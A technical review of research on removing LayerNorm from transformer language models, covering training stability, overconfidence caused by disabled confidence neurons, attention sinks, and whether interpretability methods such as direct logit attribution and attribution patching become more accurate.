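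In their experiments, logits did grow rapidly when they removed the final normalization without replacing it, and the gradients changed size throughout the network. But they trained these models without weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) lists weight decay among the ways to control runaway logits, so the logits might grow less with it.

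*Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (Sharma and Vu, 2026) provides an independent check using looped language models, which pass the residual stream through the same stack of blocks several times. In the paper's models with 44 and 129 million parameters, less than one part in 100 million of the gradient pointed along the final vector when an RMSNorm came before the logits. Without it, the share was about 5 to 7%. When Sharma and Vu multiplied the final vectors of a published 1.4-billion-parameter model by factors from 0.1 to 10, the loss hardly changed with the final RMSNorm in place but changed sharply without it.

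This confirms the mathematics, but the looped models without a final normalization had shorter vectors than those with it. Their average lengths stayed between 15 and 77. In the models with a final normalization, lengths reached about 5,700 to 56,000 unless a penalty limited them, because the loss did not depend on length and nothing else restrained it. Sharma and Vu also trained two 1.4-billion-parameter models on about 1.3 billion tokens each, and removing the final normalization barely changed the training loss (4.999 against 4.987). All these models kept normalization inside the blocks, so they are easier cases than a fully normalization-free model. Still, they show that removing the last normalization layer risks runaway growth but does not always cause it.

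### A loss that fixes the scale

To make removal of the last layer safer, Kanavalau and colleagues add a penalty on the scale of the final residual stream:

$$L_{\mathrm{aux}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma - s)^2\big].$$

The target $s$ is the average σ at the end of the warmup, and it never changes afterwards. For RMSNorm, the gradient of this penalty for one token is

$$\frac{2\lambda(\sigma-s)}{d\,\sigma}\,h,$$

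which points purely along $h$. If σ is above the target, a training step shortens the vector, and if it is below, the step lengthens it.

The auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues is almost the same, but its target is the average σ of the current batch. If all tokens have the same σ, that loss is zero whatever the value, so the whole stream can grow without a penalty. A fixed target prevents this. When the target was fixed, logit growth was much weaker, and gradients in models without any normalization became about as large as in those that kept the final layer.

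Neither a final normalization layer nor this penalty fully limits the logits, because the unembedding weights can also grow. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) traces the problem of diverging logits to the training of PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022. PaLM had a final normalization layer, but its developers still introduced z-loss, a penalty that acts on the logits directly.

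### Training without normalization from the start

Researchers were trying to do without normalization before most of today's language models existed. Fixup (2019) rescaled the initial weights of deep residual networks so that their activations did not explode. ReZero (2020) multiplied each layer's update by a learned number that started at zero, so the network initially passed its input through unchanged. Later researchers built image networks without normalization and transformers with modified attention, but language model developers kept using normalization.

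*Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes a 330-million-parameter model that was trained without learnable RMSNorm layers but still keeps some normalization. The model applies RMSNorm without learned gains after each attention layer and also normalizes the queries and keys.

As a compromise, TaperNorm keeps normalization early in training, when instability is worst, and removes it later. Results from *Towards Verifiable Transformers* also favor this order. GPT-2-sized models trained from scratch with BandNorm, a substitute built from simple piecewise-linear steps, ended with losses of about 3.32 and 3.33 on OpenWebText. A model that was trained with LayerNorm and then had it removed reached 3.21, although it also had 5,000 extra training steps.

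Kanavalau and colleagues tested TaperNorm on TinyStories, a dataset of short, simple stories written by language models. They trained 8-block transformers with 1 to 30 million parameters, using six random seeds for each size. The table gives the average validation loss, with the gap to the RMSNorm baseline in parentheses. Both tapered versions used the fixed-target penalty.

| Parameters | RMSNorm baseline | Internal layers removed | All layers removed |
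|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.1538 | 2.1852 (+1.46%) | 2.1930 (+1.82%) |
| 3 million | 1.7561 | 1.7828 (+1.52%) | 1.7874 (+1.78%) |
| 9 million | 1.4620 | 1.4837 (+1.48%) | 1.4837 (+1.48%) |
| 30 million | 1.2768 | 1.2859 (+0.71%) | 1.2868 (+0.78%) |

Most of the gap to the baseline comes from removing the internal normalization layers. Removing the final one as well widens the gap by less than 0.4 percentage points, and at 30 million parameters the difference between the two versions is smaller than the spread between seeds. The gap halves at the largest model size but is flat across the three smaller ones, so this is weak evidence that it would keep shrinking.

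The full-removal result at 9 million parameters excludes one of the six runs, which had an unusually high loss, so the average looks better than what someone training a single model should expect. At 30 million parameters, the spread across runs was about four times as large with all normalization layers removed as with only the internal ones removed. Kanavalau and colleagues keep the final layer by default because removing it raises the loss only slightly on average but makes training less reliable.

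Removing only the internal layers also gives nearly all of the speedup. On an H100 GPU, the 30-million-parameter model with its scales folded in processed text 1.13 to 1.22 times as fast as the baseline. That test timed single passes over whole sequences, so the speedup may differ when a model generates text token by token. Larger models will probably gain less, since matrix multiplications take up more of their running time.

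### The comparison on GPT-2

Kanavalau and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with TaperLN for the same number of steps as Baroni and colleagues and compared the results with the published FakeLN models. The last column shows results for a model that keeps its final LayerNorm.

| Model | Text | FakeLN, all layers | TaperLN, all layers | TaperLN, internal layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | OpenWebText | 3.0797 | 3.0685 | 3.0584 |
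| | The Pile | 2.8852 | 2.8326 | 2.8381 |
| | Pile-filtered | 2.8757 | 2.8416 | 2.8374 |
| Medium | OpenWebText | 2.7642 | 2.7715 | 2.7550 |
| | The Pile | 2.6579 | 2.6248 | 2.5937 |
| | Pile-filtered | 2.6352 | 2.6191 | 2.5936 |
| Large | OpenWebText | 2.6384 | 2.6230 | 2.6277 |
| | The Pile | 2.7504 | 2.6539 | 2.7860 |
| | Pile-filtered | 2.5159 | 2.4814 | 2.4910 |
| XL | OpenWebText | 2.5052 | 2.5305 | 2.5144 |
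| | The Pile | 130.2197 | 2.6504 | 2.5303 |
| | Pile-filtered | 2.3992 | 2.4000 | 2.3844 |

Of the two methods that remove every layer, TaperLN has the lower loss in nine of twelve cases. FakeLN has the lower loss on OpenWebText for Medium and XL, and slightly lower loss on the filtered Pile for XL. TaperLN also avoids the few extremely overconfident predictions that cause FakeLN's average loss of 130.

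TaperLN's least encouraging result is for XL on OpenWebText, where its gap to the vanilla fine-tuned model is 0.051, twice FakeLN's 0.025. XL is also the largest model anyone has tried TaperLN on. Keeping the final LayerNorm lowers the loss on all three sets of text for Medium and XL, but raises it on all three for Large. The table has only one result per model and method, so some of these differences may be chance.

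TaperLN is simpler to use because it needs no schedule of separate removals. Kanavalau and colleagues also report that they did little tuning. But they started with the learning rates and other settings that Baroni and colleagues had used a lot of compute to find, so the experiment doesn't show how much tuning a new model would need.

### Large outliers in newer models

It is unclear how well TaperNorm would work on newer, larger models, partly because of outliers, which are a few activations hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. GPT-2 has them in its first tokens, which is why those tokens' vectors are so long, and TaperLN worked despite them. Kanavalau and colleagues did not test it on the outliers of any newer model. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model whose largest activation was about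 6,000. They argue that such outliers are useful because of normalization, since one huge coordinate raises σ and dividing by σ then shrinks all the others. When they capped activations at 100 and left normalization in place, training diverged. A fixed scale would remove this mechanism entirely.

Outliers could also distort the choice of $c$. If one token in a sequence of 1,024 has a σ 100 times as large as the others, and all gains equal 1, the least-squares formula gives a $c$ of about 0.10. A $c$ of 1 would suit the other 1,023 tokens, so their vectors would be about a tenth of their normal length. With a σ only 10 times as large, roughly as in GPT-2, $c$ would be 0.92. The gains should reduce this effect, since the formula takes them into account and Qiu and colleagues found very small ones in the coordinates with outliers (0.006 in one case, against an average of about 1).

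A model whose normalization is removed during pretraining may never develop outlier activations. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the largest activations depend on how a model's normalization layers are arranged, and a different arrangement suppresses them. Removing normalization is harder in a finished model that already has outliers, and GPT-2 is the only such model in the TaperNorm experiments.

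## How does a model behave differently once LayerNorm is gone?

The LayerNorm-free GPT-2 models come close to ordinary GPT-2 in average loss and still write fluent English, but average loss gives little information about how sure a model is of its predictions or how it arrives at them. The models' confidence, some of their neurons and their treatment of the first token have changed, and the largest model fails completely on a few unusual inputs.

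### The models are overconfident

Baroni and colleagues noticed during development that their LayerNorm-free models were more confident than the originals. They measured this partly by the entropy of the output distribution, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, which is equivalent to going from an even choice among about 17 tokens to one among about 13.

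A better model should make more confident predictions, so lower entropy can be a sign of improvement. But if tokens occurred exactly as often as a model predicted, its average loss would equal its average entropy. Medium's loss on the filtered Pile text rose by about 0.10 relative to the original while its entropy fell by 0.33, so its predictions became more confident but less accurate.

The other measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It rose to 0.034 in GPT-2 Medium. The 2025 preprint gives the original model's error as 0.0019, which falls outside its own 95% confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. The intended value is almost certainly 0.019, close to the 0.022 it reports for the original GPT-2 XL. With that correction, Medium's calibration error nearly doubled.

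These figures compare the LayerNorm-free Medium with the original, so they include any effect of fine-tuning itself. For XL, the group also measured the vanilla fine-tuned model, on 1,000 sequences of filtered Pile text:

| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Loss minus entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.146 | 0.022 |
| Vanilla fine-tuned | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.182 | 0.022 |
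| LayerNorm-free | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.187 | 0.025 |

XL's changes are much smaller than Medium's, and the two measures of overconfidence point to different causes. The difference between loss and entropy suggests that nearly all of XL's extra overconfidence comes from fine-tuning on OpenWebText, since the control has it too. Judged by calibration error, all of it comes from removing LayerNorm. It is hard to say how much of Medium's larger change comes from removing LayerNorm without the same figures for its control.

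### How a neuron can lower confidence through LayerNorm

One likely cause was a small group of neurons in the last MLP layer. Katz and Belinkov noticed in 2023 that some GPT-2 neurons have large output weights but hardly affect the logits, and speculated that these neurons add a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues found them independently and named them entropy neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). When they increased one such neuron's activation, σ at the final LayerNorm rose sharply and the output distribution became flatter, but the ranking of the tokens hardly changed. They compared this to raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random. They also found an "anti-entropy" neuron that lowers σ and makes predictions sharper.

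Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, then explained the mechanism. (Baroni and colleagues call the neurons confidence neurons.) A neuron with activation $n$ and output weights $w$ adds $nw$ to the residual stream. If $r$ is everything else in the stream, the logits after folding are

$$z = \frac{(r + nw)\,W_U}{\sigma(r+nw)}.$$

The neuron reduces confidence in four steps:

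1. The unembedding $W_U$ almost ignores some directions of the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches each of 768 perpendicular directions, drop to nearly zero after about the 755th. The remaining dozen or so directions form an effective null space.
2. The neuron's output weights $w$ lie almost entirely in that space, so $wW_U \approx 0$ and the numerator stays close to $rW_U$.
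3. But $w$ is long, so a strong activation lengthens the residual stream and raises σ.
4. The larger σ shrinks all logits by the same factor. Their order stays the same, and the softmax spreads the probability more evenly.

Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, and the neuron raises σ by half. The logits become 1.33, 0.67 and 0, and the first token's probability falls from 0.665 to 0.563. The loss rises from 0.41 to 0.57 if the first token is correct, but falls from 2.41 to 1.91 if the third is correct. The neuron therefore increases the loss slightly when the model is right and reduces it by more when the model is badly wrong.

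To test whether σ carries the effect, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once with σ free to change and once with σ frozen at its original value. They tested six entropy neurons and 100 random ones in GPT-2 Small on 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing σ made no significant difference for the random neurons, but for the entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on the loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. Direct logit attribution, which freezes σ, would therefore miss much of their effect. Stolfo and colleagues also found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

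The neurons matter most when a model predicts with high confidence. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, which the model can predict confidently by copying. When they held neuron 2378 in the last layer down to its average activation on the first occurrence of the passage, the entropy of the model's predictions on the repeat fell by up to 70%. They also traced part of the neuron's activation to an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it.

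### Removal disables the neurons

With a fixed scale $\bar\sigma$, the neuron no longer affects the denominator. The logits become $(r+nw)W_U/\bar\sigma \approx rW_U/\bar\sigma$, which does not depend on the neuron's activation $n$, so the neuron can be as active as before without affecting the output.

Baroni and colleagues searched GPT-2 Medium for last-layer neurons with large output weights and a nearly uniform effect on all logits. Neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 ranked highest in the original, the vanilla fine-tuned and the LayerNorm-free model. They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average over 1,000 sequences. In the original model, this raised the loss for all three neurons, most for 3144. The effect was clearly weaker in the vanilla fine-tuned model and absent in the LayerNorm-free one. Ablating all three together lowered the original model's entropy by just over 3% but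 changed its loss by only 0.1%, as one would expect of neurons that mainly regulate confidence. In the LayerNorm-free model, neither entropy nor loss changed.

The disabled neurons kept their large weights, which isn't surprising after such short fine-tuning. At Medium's learning rate, the usual form of weight decay would shrink an unused weight by at most 0.3% in 500 steps.

It is less clear why ordinary fine-tuning also weakened them. Baroni and colleagues suspect their training settings are responsible, but write in their blog post that they have no good explanation. They also found that the effective null space had shrunk slightly in the fine-tuned versions of Small and Medium.

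The neurons that regulate confidence also matter less in larger models. In the original GPT-2 XL, the top three have about a tenth of the effect they have in Small. They seem to raise confidence instead of lowering it, but the direction is uncertain because the blog post and the preprint's appendix give conflicting descriptions. Since these neurons have so little effect in XL, removing LayerNorm should harm it less, which fits its small change in calibration.

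### Why the neurons are only part of the explanation

Ablating the three neurons in the original Medium model lowers entropy by about 0.09, roughly a quarter of the 0.33 difference between the original and LayerNorm-free models. The original has other confidence neurons, so together they could account for more of the difference, but fine-tuning could also account for some of the rest.

In a more direct test on GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three confidence neurons in the vanilla fine-tuned model to see whether it would then behave like the LayerNorm-free one. The average entropies matched, at about 2.785, but the losses still differed by about 0.06, which is nearly the whole gap between the two models before ablation (0.065 on the filtered Pile text). Losing these neurons can therefore explain the lower entropy of the LayerNorm-free model, but very little of its higher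 loss. Since the LayerNorm-free model has a higher loss than the ablated model at the same entropy, it must also be more overconfident.

Baroni and colleagues suggest that, without LayerNorm, attention and MLP layers throughout the model receive inputs that vary more in size, which may make their estimates of uncertainty less accurate. Kanavalau and colleagues point to the final layer, where removing normalization allows training to inflate the logits by increasing the norm of the residual stream. Neither group measured how much its proposed cause contributes to the GPT-2 models' overconfidence, and the 2026 conference slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* still list the question as follow-up work.

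A model without LayerNorm can still regulate its confidence in some ways. Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the log of the token's frequency. This moves the prediction toward or away from the overall distribution of tokens in text, which is a sensible default when the model is uncertain. These neurons act directly on the logits, so they should still work when LayerNorm is replaced by a fixed scale. However, the model has lost a simple way to shrink all logits by the same factor.

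### The first token loses its long vector but remains an attention sink

In ordinary GPT-2 models, the vector of a sequence's first token grows abruptly at certain attention layers and shrinks again near the output. In GPT-2 Medium, the growth happens at layer 3, where the vector's length jumps from about 500 to 3,600. In the version of Medium without LayerNorm, the length stays between roughly 300 and 500 throughout, much like that of other tokens' vectors.

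Researchers had linked these long vectors to attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere, often to the first token. Baroni and colleagues found that the share of heads giving the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% in the original Medium to 45.3% in the LayerNorm-free model, a much smaller change than the drop in the vector's length. They did not report a rate for the vanilla fine-tuned model, so some of the ten-point drop may come from fine-tuning.

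The vector's length can't produce a sink by itself, because LayerNorm in an ordinary model cancels it before the attention layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes an indirect connection between length and the sink in Llama and Qwen models. Most of a long vector's length comes from a few enormous coordinates, in nearly the same proportions every time. Dividing by σ shrinks all the other coordinates almost to zero, so the attention layer receives practically the same vector whatever the first token is. This gives the heads a stable target.

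A fixed scale rules out this method, but a head only needs some reliable way to recognize the first token. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and only the first token can attend to nothing but itself. Either fact could identify the first token without a long vector. Baroni and colleagues also conclude that the models probably have other mechanisms, though they did not identify one.

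Experiments with larger models also show that the two phenomena can come apart. For *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, the researchers trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and varied only the normalization:

| Normalization | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| RMSNorm on each layer's input and output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
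| Dynamic Tanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

The three models have similar perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so they predict text about equally well. The Dynamic Tanh model has the smallest activations of the three and the most attention sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites another intervention, V-scale, which weakens the gradients through the value path during training. V-scale also suppressed the extreme activations, but the sinks persisted.

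The fixed scale probably does more than the auxiliary loss to shorten the first-token vectors in GPT-2, since training has to shorten vectors that normalization no longer rescales. The auxiliary loss presumably contributes, because it penalizes differences in σ between tokens, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same shortening in runs without it. The penalty also applies only at the final layer, where the first token's vector has already shrunk in an ordinary model, so it puts no direct pressure on the layers where the vector is longest.

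### A few unusual inputs break GPT-2 XL

The LayerNorm-free XL performs close to the original on The Pile, except on three of 10,000 sequences, which push its average loss to 130.2. Its median loss per token is 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original, and the range that covers 99.9% of tokens reaches 48.6, compared with 43.0. In the three bad sequences, the average loss per token must be around 400,000, and Baroni and colleagues report individual values of up to 5 million.

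One of the three is a court opinion with page breaks, and the other two contain program code. The first token with a loss above 50 is a form feed (the character for a page break) in one, a tab in another and a newline in the third, each directly after a newline. The fine-tuning data contained no characters or combinations like these.

The failure spreads well beyond the unusual character. In one code sample, the first tab has a loss of 51, and the model handles the next several lines. Then, at the start of a new function, the loss jumps to about 600,000 on an ordinary pair of parentheses and stays in the thousands or higher for the tokens that follow. Attention probably spreads the error to later tokens, and there is no LayerNorm to shrink the vectors back to a standard length.

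The final LayerNorm also limits how high a model's loss can go. In GPT-2 XL, the vector it passes to the unembedding has length $\sqrt{1600} = 40$, apart from the fixed gain and bias. If $u_i$ is the unembedding vector of token $i$ after folding, the logits of tokens $i$ and $j$ can differ by at most $40\,\lVert u_i - u_j\rVert$, apart from a constant, for any input. Replacing the final LayerNorm with a fixed scale removes this limit, so the loss can reach 5 million if the final vector is long enough.

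Unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain the failure, since the vanilla fine-tuned XL was trained on the same data and works on The Pile. The normalization-free XL that Kanavalau and colleagues made with their gradual method works there too. But a LayerNorm-free model can perform well on familiar text and still fail on other text. For experiments on source code, where many lines begin with a tab, researchers would have to check the loss of each sequence before relying on the average loss.

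## Do attribution methods become more accurate without normalization?

Researchers wanted to remove LayerNorm largely because they hoped this would make attribution methods exact. Baroni and colleagues tested two of these methods on GPT-2 Small with LayerNorm removed. Direct logit attribution (DLA) necessarily became exact, but attribution patching did not improve, even though researchers had largely blamed its errors on LayerNorm.

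### Direct logit attribution becomes exact

DLA differs from a component's direct effect because subtracting the component's output $c$ from the final residual stream $r$ changes σ, which DLA holds fixed. A LayerNorm-free model has no σ to change. Its final layer is a fixed affine map $xA + b$, so the direct effect is

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = (rA+b)\,W_U - \big((r-c)A+b\big)W_U = cA\,W_U.$$

Everything except $c$ cancels, and $cAW_U$ is also what DLA computes, provided that it leaves out the bias $b$, which belongs to no component.

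With a real normalization layer, removing $c$ changes the scale from $\sigma$ to some $\sigma'$. After folding, and ignoring the constant bias, the gap is

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) - \mathrm{DE}(c) = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)\big(\text{logit} - \mathrm{DLA}(c)\big).$$

The second factor is the other components' total contribution to the logit, so a small change in scale can cause a large error. Suppose the logit is 15, a head's DLA is 0.1, and removing the head shrinks σ by 1%. The error is then about 0.15 and the direct effect is about −0.05, so DLA has the wrong sign.

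Baroni and colleagues computed both quantities for the logit of the correct next token, for every attention head of GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile. They summarized the gap as a normalized mean absolute error:

$$\mathrm{NMAE} = \frac{\text{average of } |\mathrm{DLA}-\mathrm{DE}|}{\text{average of } |\mathrm{DE}|}.$$

| GPT-2 Small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
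|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Vanilla fine-tuned | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| LayerNorm-free | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

The NMAE averages errors and effects over all heads and tokens before dividing, so the largest ones dominate it. An NMAE of 49% therefore does not mean that DLA is off by half for a typical head. If one head has a direct effect of 1 and another 0.01, and DLA misses both by 0.1, the NMAE is about 20%, but the error for the second head is ten times its effect. The NMAE also does not measure how often DLA ranks heads in the wrong order.

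The intervals for the two models with LayerNorm overlap heavily, so fine-tuning may not have made DLA worse. The intervals are also wide for a sample of half a million tokens, which suggests that a few heads or sequences account for much of the error. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, but it changes the second factor in the formula above and therefore the percentage. Rushing and Nanda therefore shift the logits to an average of zero before measuring.

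Any model whose final layer is affine would produce the zero in the last row, even one with random weights, so measuring it mainly checks the code. The experiment's empirical finding is the size of the error in the original GPT-2 Small, where researchers had been using DLA for years.

This result depends only on the final normalization layer. GPT-2 would have exact DLA if that layer were removed and the other 24 remained. The default version of TaperNorm removes the internal layers but keeps the final one, so its DLA would not be exact.

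Even exact DLA measures only a component's direct effect on the output, and later layers can still compensate for a missing head. Rushing and Nanda traced part of this self-repair to small sets of MLP neurons that partly erase what earlier components wrote. These neurons have less to erase when the head's output is gone, and this mechanism remains after LayerNorm is removed.

### Why researchers blamed LayerNorm for errors in attribution patching

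Activation patching measures a component's total effect, including what it does through later layers. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect. The clean prompt might be the unfinished sentence about John, Mary and the bag, and the corrupted one might swap the names so that the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". A researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, replaces one activation $a$ with its value from the clean prompt, and records how far the output moves toward the clean answer:

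$$\Delta = f(x_{\text{corr}};\, a \leftarrow a_{\text{clean}}) - f(x_{\text{corr}}).$$

Here $f$ is usually the difference between the logits of the two names. Each activation requires its own run, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a first-order approximation:

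$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a f(x_{\text{corr}}) \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}).$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every activation at once. The estimate is exact if $f$ changes linearly as $a$ moves from its corrupted to its clean value, and any curvature along the way causes an error.

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of attribution errors because the derivative of a normalization step is zero along the vector's own direction. Kramár and colleagues calculate the resulting error in a toy model that only scales a vector to length 1. If the old and new vectors both have length 1 and are separated by an angle θ, the gradient estimate includes the change perpendicular to the old vector but omits the decrease along it, which leaves an error of $1-\cos\theta$. This error is 0.06 at 20 degrees, 0.5 at 60 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees. Freezing the scale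 gives no error in this case.

But if the new vector points the same way and is 50% longer, the gradient is exact and freezing the scale gives an error of 0.5. Kramár and colleagues conclude that freezing probably helps when a patch replaces the whole residual stream, since the two streams may point in quite different directions but have similar lengths. Freezing generally does not help when the patch is small compared with the stream, such as a single head's output. They did not test this in a real model.

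### The test on 480 prompts

Baroni and colleagues tested the residual stream before each of GPT-2 Small's 12 blocks, where they expected LayerNorm to hurt accuracy most. They used 480 indirect-object prompts like the one above, with varying names, places and objects, and paired each with versions that had the names in other orders. All prompts were the same length and had names in the same positions.

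For each block, Baroni and colleagues summed the absolute errors of attribution patching over all token positions in the vanilla fine-tuned model, then subtracted the same sum for the LayerNorm-free model. The difference averaged −0.026 over blocks, with a standard deviation of 0.082, where a positive value would mean that removing LayerNorm had helped. The original GPT-2 Small gave similar patching results to the other two models. They concluded that the errors probably come from other nonlinearities, and the 2026 conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, still lists the result among its main findings.

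The average is small compared with the variation between blocks, so it is consistent with no change or a slight change in either direction. Accuracy could also have improved at some depths and worsened at others. If the group scaled the logit difference in the usual way, with 0 for the corrupted prompt and 1 for the clean one, the average is 2.6% of that range. This is an absolute difference, so it does not show how large the change was relative to the error.

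The finding cannot hold everywhere in the model. In a LayerNorm-free model, only an affine map remains after the last block, so attribution patching of logit differences is exact there for the same reason that DLA is. The test did not cover this case, because all 12 sites had at least one attention layer and one MLP layer between them and the output.

### The nonlinearities that remain

Attention contains two of them. The first is the softmax that turns attention scores into weights. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, the softmax is almost flat, so the gradient is close to zero even if a patch would redirect the head completely. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and the score difference is 6, which gives the first token a weight of 0.998. A patch that lowers the difference to −2 cuts this weight by 0.88, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.02.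 Kramár and colleagues found many such errors in Pythia-12B. They fixed most of them by recomputing the softmax exactly for patched queries and keys and using gradients for the rest of the model.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem. If a head attends equally to two tokens that carry the same information, lowering one token's attention score moves attention to the other and leaves the output unchanged. Both scores therefore get a gradient near zero, although the output would change if both fell. Activation patching also misses this effect if it changes only one score at a time.

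The second nonlinearity in attention is the product of queries and keys. Both depend on the residual stream, so an attention score is roughly quadratic in it. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3 and weights of 4 and 5 give a score of (3 × 4)(3 × 5) = 180. The gradient predicts that setting the input to zero would lower the score by 360, twice the true amount.

Removing LayerNorm may even make this product harder to approximate. In an ordinary model, lengthening a token's residual stream vector does not affect its queries and keys, because normalization cancels the change. With a fixed scale, lengthening every token's vector by 10% raises the attention scores by about 21%, ignoring biases. Removing one source of curvature could therefore strengthen another, which might partly explain the null result.

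MLP layers are a third source of nonlinearity, since GPT-2's activation function bends around zero. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found almost no correlation (0.04) between the curvature of a neuron's activation function and the error of attribution patching for that neuron. Most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. They describe LayerNorm as nearly linear under normal conditions, which would fit the null result, but they did not measure its share of the curvature separately.

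### How much can one task show?

Zhang and Wang also measured how the error of attribution patching varies by task. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the greater-than task, a model has to complete a sentence about a war by giving an end year later than the start year.

| Model | Indirect object | Greater-than | Factual completion |
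|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18.1% | 44.1% | not tested |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |

For GPT-2 Small, the error on the greater-than task is more than twice the error on the indirect-object task. The prompts may explain part of this difference, because Zhang and Wang swapped names in the indirect-object task but inserted a random token in the others. They chose GPT-2 on the indirect-object task because they expected attribution patching to work well there. These figures are for heads rather than the whole residual stream, but they are a reason not to generalize from the indirect-object task alone.

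The 480 prompts are built on the same pattern, so they mostly repeat the same few errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that each component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt within a task. In their GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. A second task would probably have been more informative than more prompts with different names and places.

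### Normalization may matter once the other errors are gone

Removing one source of error while others remain is a weak test of its importance, because errors can mask or cancel each other. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) addressed several sources at once by treating the normalization scale, the attention weights and the nonlinear part of the activation function as constants in the backward pass. On 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts, this raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large. The residual stream also had some of the largest gains. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from treating the normalization scale as a constant.

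Edin and colleagues tested the effect of freezing the normalization scale separately. Their method, GIM, freezes the scale, halves the gradient through products and softens the softmax in the backward pass. They used it to find the input tokens that matter most to a model's answer, then measured how far the prediction fell when they removed those tokens. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama 3.2 1B's score was 0.69 with the full method and 0.36 without the frozen scale. Gemma 2 2B's score fell from 0.59 to 0.37. But for Qwen2.5 3B, leaving the scale unfrozen raised the score on five of six datasets and made no difference on the sixth.

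The GIM result is the best evidence that normalization can distort gradient-based attribution. But unlike attribution patching, GIM is meant to estimate what happens when several interacting parts change together, and Zhang and Wang found it worse than plain attribution patching at predicting the effects of single components in 12 of 13 comparisons. The GIM result is compatible with Baroni and colleagues' result, because removing LayerNorm alone may do little for attribution patching, while handling the scale well may still matter for a method that also corrects for attention.

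If the only goal is better estimates, correcting them is easier than retraining the model. Zhang and Wang add a second-order term for the curvature and split the patch into small steps. With five steps, this cut the error for GPT-2 Small on indirect objects from 18.1% to 3.0%, but took about ten times as many backward passes per head. Zhang and colleagues instead measure a few effects exactly and use the errors in those estimates to adjust the others.

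### Sparse features and circuit discovery

Many researchers trace circuits between features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to approximate activations as sparse combinations of those features. The argument for exact DLA also applies to these features. Each active feature adds a vector to the reconstructed residual stream, so in a model without LayerNorm its direct effect on the logits can be computed exactly, apart from whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Connections between features in different layers still pass through attention and MLP layers, and Zhang and Wang point out that the SAE's activation function adds curvature.

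Baroni and colleagues left to future work the question of whether circuits of sparse features are easier to find in their models. The later corrections to attribution patching described above were all tested on models with normalization. *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, which aims at exact proofs about circuits, uses a GPT-2-sized model without normalization, but its developers trained their own instead of starting from the released ones.

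## How does Dynamic Tanh replace normalization, and how well do such models train?

Dynamic Tanh (DyT) came from research on whether transformers can train without normalization, not from interpretability research. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) first examined LayerNorm in a trained image classifier, a trained image generator and a trained speech model. For several layers, they plotted each input value against its output value, measured before the gain and bias.

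LayerNorm only subtracts each token's mean and divides by its σ, so the points for any single token lie on a straight line. The lines have different slopes because σ differs between tokens. In the deeper layers, the lines together form an S-shaped curve that flattens toward both ends.

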